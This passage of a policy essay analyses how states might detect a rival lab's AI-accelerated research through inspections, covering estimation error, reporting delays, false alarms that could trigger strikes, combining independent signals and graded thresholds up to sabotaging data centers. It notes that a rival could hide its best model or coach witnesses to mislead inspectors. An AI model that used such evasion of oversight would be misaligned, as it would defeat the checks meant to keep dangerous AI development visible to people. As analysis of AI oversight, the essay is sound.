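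Anthropic can reasonably tolerate false alarms, because each one would lead only to an outside review and some extra precautions. A state that follows through on its threats can't, because a false alarm could lead it to attack a project that posed no danger, and the retaliation might lead to war. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. If they instead miss a real breakthrough, China could reach superintelligence first.

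Inspectors in a hostile country would probably do worse than METR. If their error were twice METR's on a log scale, an estimate of 2x would have a 90% range from about 0.9x to 4.6x, and there would be a one in twelve chance that the rival's progress hadn't sped up at all. This range covers only honest errors. If the rival has hidden its best model, the whole range is in the wrong place, and widening it would help much less than finding the model.

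Much larger speedups would be easier to recognize. Suppose inspectors only had to tell a lab at 2x from a lab at 10x, the figure in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, and set the threshold at 4.5x, halfway between them on a log scale. With METR's error, they would misclassify the lab in fewer than one in a thousand inspections, and with twice that error, in about one in eighteen.

But a state that waited for such a clear signal might have no time left to respond. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. In that time, a lab moving ten times as fast as before would make more than two years of progress at its old pace. By the time inspectors were certain of their findings, those findings could be out of date.

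Smaller speedups take time to show up in the data. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend, and the public evidence doesn't rule out a single jump. If a lab on that trend suddenly doubled its pace, its scores would take about five months to get equally far above the old line. Inspectors who wanted to rule out a single jump would then have to wait for more models. Until then, they might accurately report no clear sign of an acceleration. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but it did not publish this finding until November.

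Delay also makes false alarms more dangerous. A state that expects its information to arrive late may decide to strike on suspicion, and its rival knows this. AI Frontiers describes how each side could then convince itself to attack first, because it expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence. This could happen even if neither side had a dangerous project.

### A speedup as one signal among several

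An estimate too weak to justify an attack can still be useful alongside other evidence. In the example of 20 inspections, the chance that the rival is at 3x is 5% before the inspectors arrive. If their estimate reaches 2x, that chance rises to about 28%. Suppose they also find that the lab has moved a large share of its chips to AI agents working for its own researchers, and that this is three times as likely at a lab at 3x as at one at 1.5x. The chance then rises to 54%. If several former employees also describe AI choosing and running most of the experiments, and this is again three times as likely at the faster lab, the chance reaches 78%.

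The calculation assumes that the three signals are independent. They wouldn't be if the lab had supplied all of them, since a government that mislabels its computing logs can also coach its former employees. A survey and an interview with the same people shouldn't count as separate evidence either. States would therefore want some signals that are hard for the rival to control, such as electricity use, chip imports and the performance of models it sells abroad. AI Frontiers recommends tracking many more indicators than chips and data centers, including algorithms, talent and energy, and agreeing on clear thresholds for action.

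Different thresholds can lead to different actions. At 28%, a state could reasonably ask its rival for an explanation or another inspection, and an innocent rival would have some reason to agree. Two states could also decide in advance that an estimate of 2x entitles either of them to more frequent inspections. A mistake here would waste some time and reveal some secrets. Before sabotaging a data center, a state should want strong evidence that doesn't depend on a guess about how fast the rival would have gone without AI. Proof that the rival has handed its research over to AI and is hiding the resulting models would qualify.
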